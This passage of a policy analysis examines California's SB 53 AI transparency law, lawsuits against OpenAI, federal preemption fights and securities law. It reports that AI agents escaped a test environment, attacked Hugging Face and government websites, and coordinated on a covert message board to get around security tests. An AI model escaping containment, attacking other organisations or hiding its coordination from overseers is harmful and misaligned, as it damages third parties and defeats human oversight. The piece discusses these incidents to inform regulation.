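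OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, which "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

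Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change how the company tests its models or to give up profits would matter far more. No court has ruled on any of this.

Other states are relying on similar laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI in August that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent, says OpenAI failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment really was isolated.

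These laws can apply even when nobody is hurt, which makes them useful where SB 53 is too narrow. But they work slowly. California sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the incident, and by then the company had released GPT-6 Astra.

### Choices that California still has to make

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues think that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape California's policy for years. Some of the contributors now have a stake in those decisions. One has joined the state office that receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, is at OpenAI.

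The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why it is hard to decide how detailed companies' promises should be. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to use a particular safeguard, so if California punishes only broken promises, companies have a reason to write vaguer ones. The state could prevent this by setting a minimum level of detail. New York has gone some way toward that with a law that requires detail and lets a state office write further rules.

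Sorting incidents becomes harder as the reporting threshold falls. If five developers each reported 80 cases a year, the office would receive 400, more than one a day, and its staff would have to decide which needed an immediate response. They could start with cases where a model reached another organization's systems, hid what it was doing or was still running.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and check companies' claims. The state has made a start with two laws that Newsom signed in September. One sets up a framework for independent AI audits, and the other creates a registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 still does not require an audit.

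Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles. It finds partial alignment on three (security, transparency and cooperation), vague alignment on five, and none on the other two, data stewardship and explainability. It concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

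Some of these ratings mark a disclosure law down for lacking things it was never meant to cover, such as rules on data quality. The conclusion is also slightly too harsh, because SB 53 requires companies to report the results of their assessments and follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project could make both of its complaints only because OpenAI had published its intentions. But the analysis is right about proof, since an outsider can notice that a rating is missing from a system card but can't tell whether a published rating was given honestly.

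### Did the disclosures make a difference?

Evaluators should judge a disclosure law by whether outsiders learned something new, whether they learned it in time to act, and whether anyone acted, rather than by the number of documents published. Before crediting the law, they should also ask whether the company would have disclosed the same thing without it.

| Question | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hugging Face incident |
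|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders learn something new? | Yes: OpenAI's narrow reading of its own safeguards | Yes: agents had escaped a test and attacked another company |
| Was it in time? | Too late to affect the release | Too late for Hugging Face, but in time to improve later testing |
| Did anyone act? | A watchdog complained; no public penalty | OpenAI changed its safeguards, members of Congress wrote a bill, and California sued |
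| Did SB 53 cause the disclosure? | Probably not, since OpenAI already published system cards | No, since the state said the incident fell below the threshold |

SB 53 mattered in the GPT-5.3-Codex case because it turned an embarrassing inconsistency into a possible violation. But OpenAI released the system card with the model, so nobody outside the company could press for the safeguards before release. A rule requiring the card two weeks earlier would have let outsiders do so while OpenAI could still change its plans.

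The Hugging Face disclosures led to much more action. After OpenAI's July announcement, METR investigated and found that 1,200 agents had gone rogue and used a covert message board to discuss ways around security tests, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026). OpenAI published its own findings on August 26. But an earlier warning might have been the most useful. If OpenAI knew in June that its models had entered Australian government websites, a prompt report could have led it or others to check the test environment before July. The news accounts do not give the date when OpenAI found out.

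Both cases involve a company that published a lot. Outsiders would have no case to study if a developer disclosed nothing, so any judgment based on known cases will tend to make disclosure look better than it is.

### The case for going beyond transparency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported SB 53 but now considers laws like it inadequate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that while the dangers were still unclear, Anthropic favored transparency because detailed rules could easily have missed the real ones, and disclosure would produce the evidence for more precise laws later. He thinks it is now time for those laws, citing mainly the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

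Amodei would require every model above a compute threshold to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. A government agency or licensed private organizations could do the testing. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protection against political favoritism.

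The power to block a model would fill a gap in SB 53. A developer must report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours, but ARI points out that the law gives California no emergency power to stop the model. The comparison with airplanes is weaker on testing, because engineers know far more about why airplanes fail than about why AI models do. A regulator with immature tests will sometimes block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Disclosing test methods is therefore more important under Amodei's plan, since outsiders would need to check the regulator's judgment as well as the company's.

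In November, Amodei based his proposals for a federal law on five principles: embedded evaluators, the waiting period before a model can help build its successor, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and "pacing the frontier". The last continues his September proposal that democratic governments and industry jointly control the speed of AI development, while the United States seeks safety agreements with China and keeps its export controls. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that these requirements will have much effect, because the leading labs already test their models and lawmakers would still have to define what counts as good enough.

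In September, the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said they did not see the agreement as a replacement for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### Bans, regulatory capture and competitiveness

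Some critics think testing rules are also too weak. In October 2025, AI company employees and many others signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. On this view, a report on a system that nobody can control would come too late to help.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. To keep that promise, Anthropic would have to recognize the danger and admit it, and outsiders could check neither without access to its evidence. Mowshowitz reasonably asks in reply whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country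 and company joined it. A ban would need disclosure too, because a government cannot enforce a limit on training without knowing who is training what.

Opponents of regulation suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that suit them, which economists call regulatory capture. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* reproduces a November 2025 draft that blames state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" and calls SB 53 burdensome and its premise "purely speculative". The claim that the premise is speculative is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into other organizations' systems. SB 53 would also do little to keep out new competitors, because most of its duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Capture is a more serious worry when a large developer helps write the rules for its own inspection.

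The other common fear is that regulation will make California less competitive. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the United States. Evidently, a law that mostly requires documents did not drive investors away. But half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the figure can't show how investors would respond to a regulator that could block a product.

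### The fight over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Technology companies say that different rules in each state are expensive to follow. Their opponents reply that Congress has passed no comparable law to replace the state laws.

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Wiener called it "outrageous" to block state laws while doing nothing at the federal level, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By June, the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

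Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the House members behind the FRONTIER Act, circulated a discussion draft in June that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. States could still have regulated how people use it. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

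Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the fall, would also replace some state rules with federal ones. It would still require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report incidents to the Commerce Department. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

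The draft also lets the government seek a court order to stop a model, which those laws do not, but it makes the order difficult to get. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that smaller disasters and AI-powered fraud would not qualify. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that each order would expire after 45 days and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it, so it would have to win nine times to stop a model for a year.

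Wiblin also doubts that a 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent. If he is right, the bill has a serious flaw, because the government could stop a model about to injure 51 people but perhaps not one with a substantial chance of killing everyone.

The motive for limiting the government's power is reasonable. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He notes that these are the two powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. That risk justifies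 court review, but not taking powers away from the states. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, which would preserve court review without depending on one official.

The draft is hard to reconcile with what Amodei says in public. In his November essay, he writes that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the leak by saying that preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the text. Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. But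 he also defended common federal standards for public disclosure and incident reporting, so the new version may still override much of SB 53.

In November, Baker Botts described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Congress had enacted none of them by early December, and the state laws still stand.

### Federal promises, consumer protection and securities law

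In late September, while Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign, AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The leading companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is largely voluntary. A company that advertises a safety practice and then abandons it can still face legal consequences, because it may be deceiving its customers.

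The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against such deception. In October, CBS News reported that the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). No public charges have followed. The FTC can compel answers that a journalist or an invited evaluator cannot, but it normally keeps them confidential unless it brings a case.

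Since it listed its shares on November 19, Anthropic has also had to file regular reports on its finances and the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. This could change how the company writes about safety. In August, it told the public only that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, when its private estimate was close to double. If it did this again, a shareholder could argue that the statement was a misleading half-truth.

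But securities law punishes misleading statements more readily than silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates a central part of the main antifraud rule only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Anthropic to publish less about its unreleased models. Only a law that requires specific safety disclosures would remove that option.
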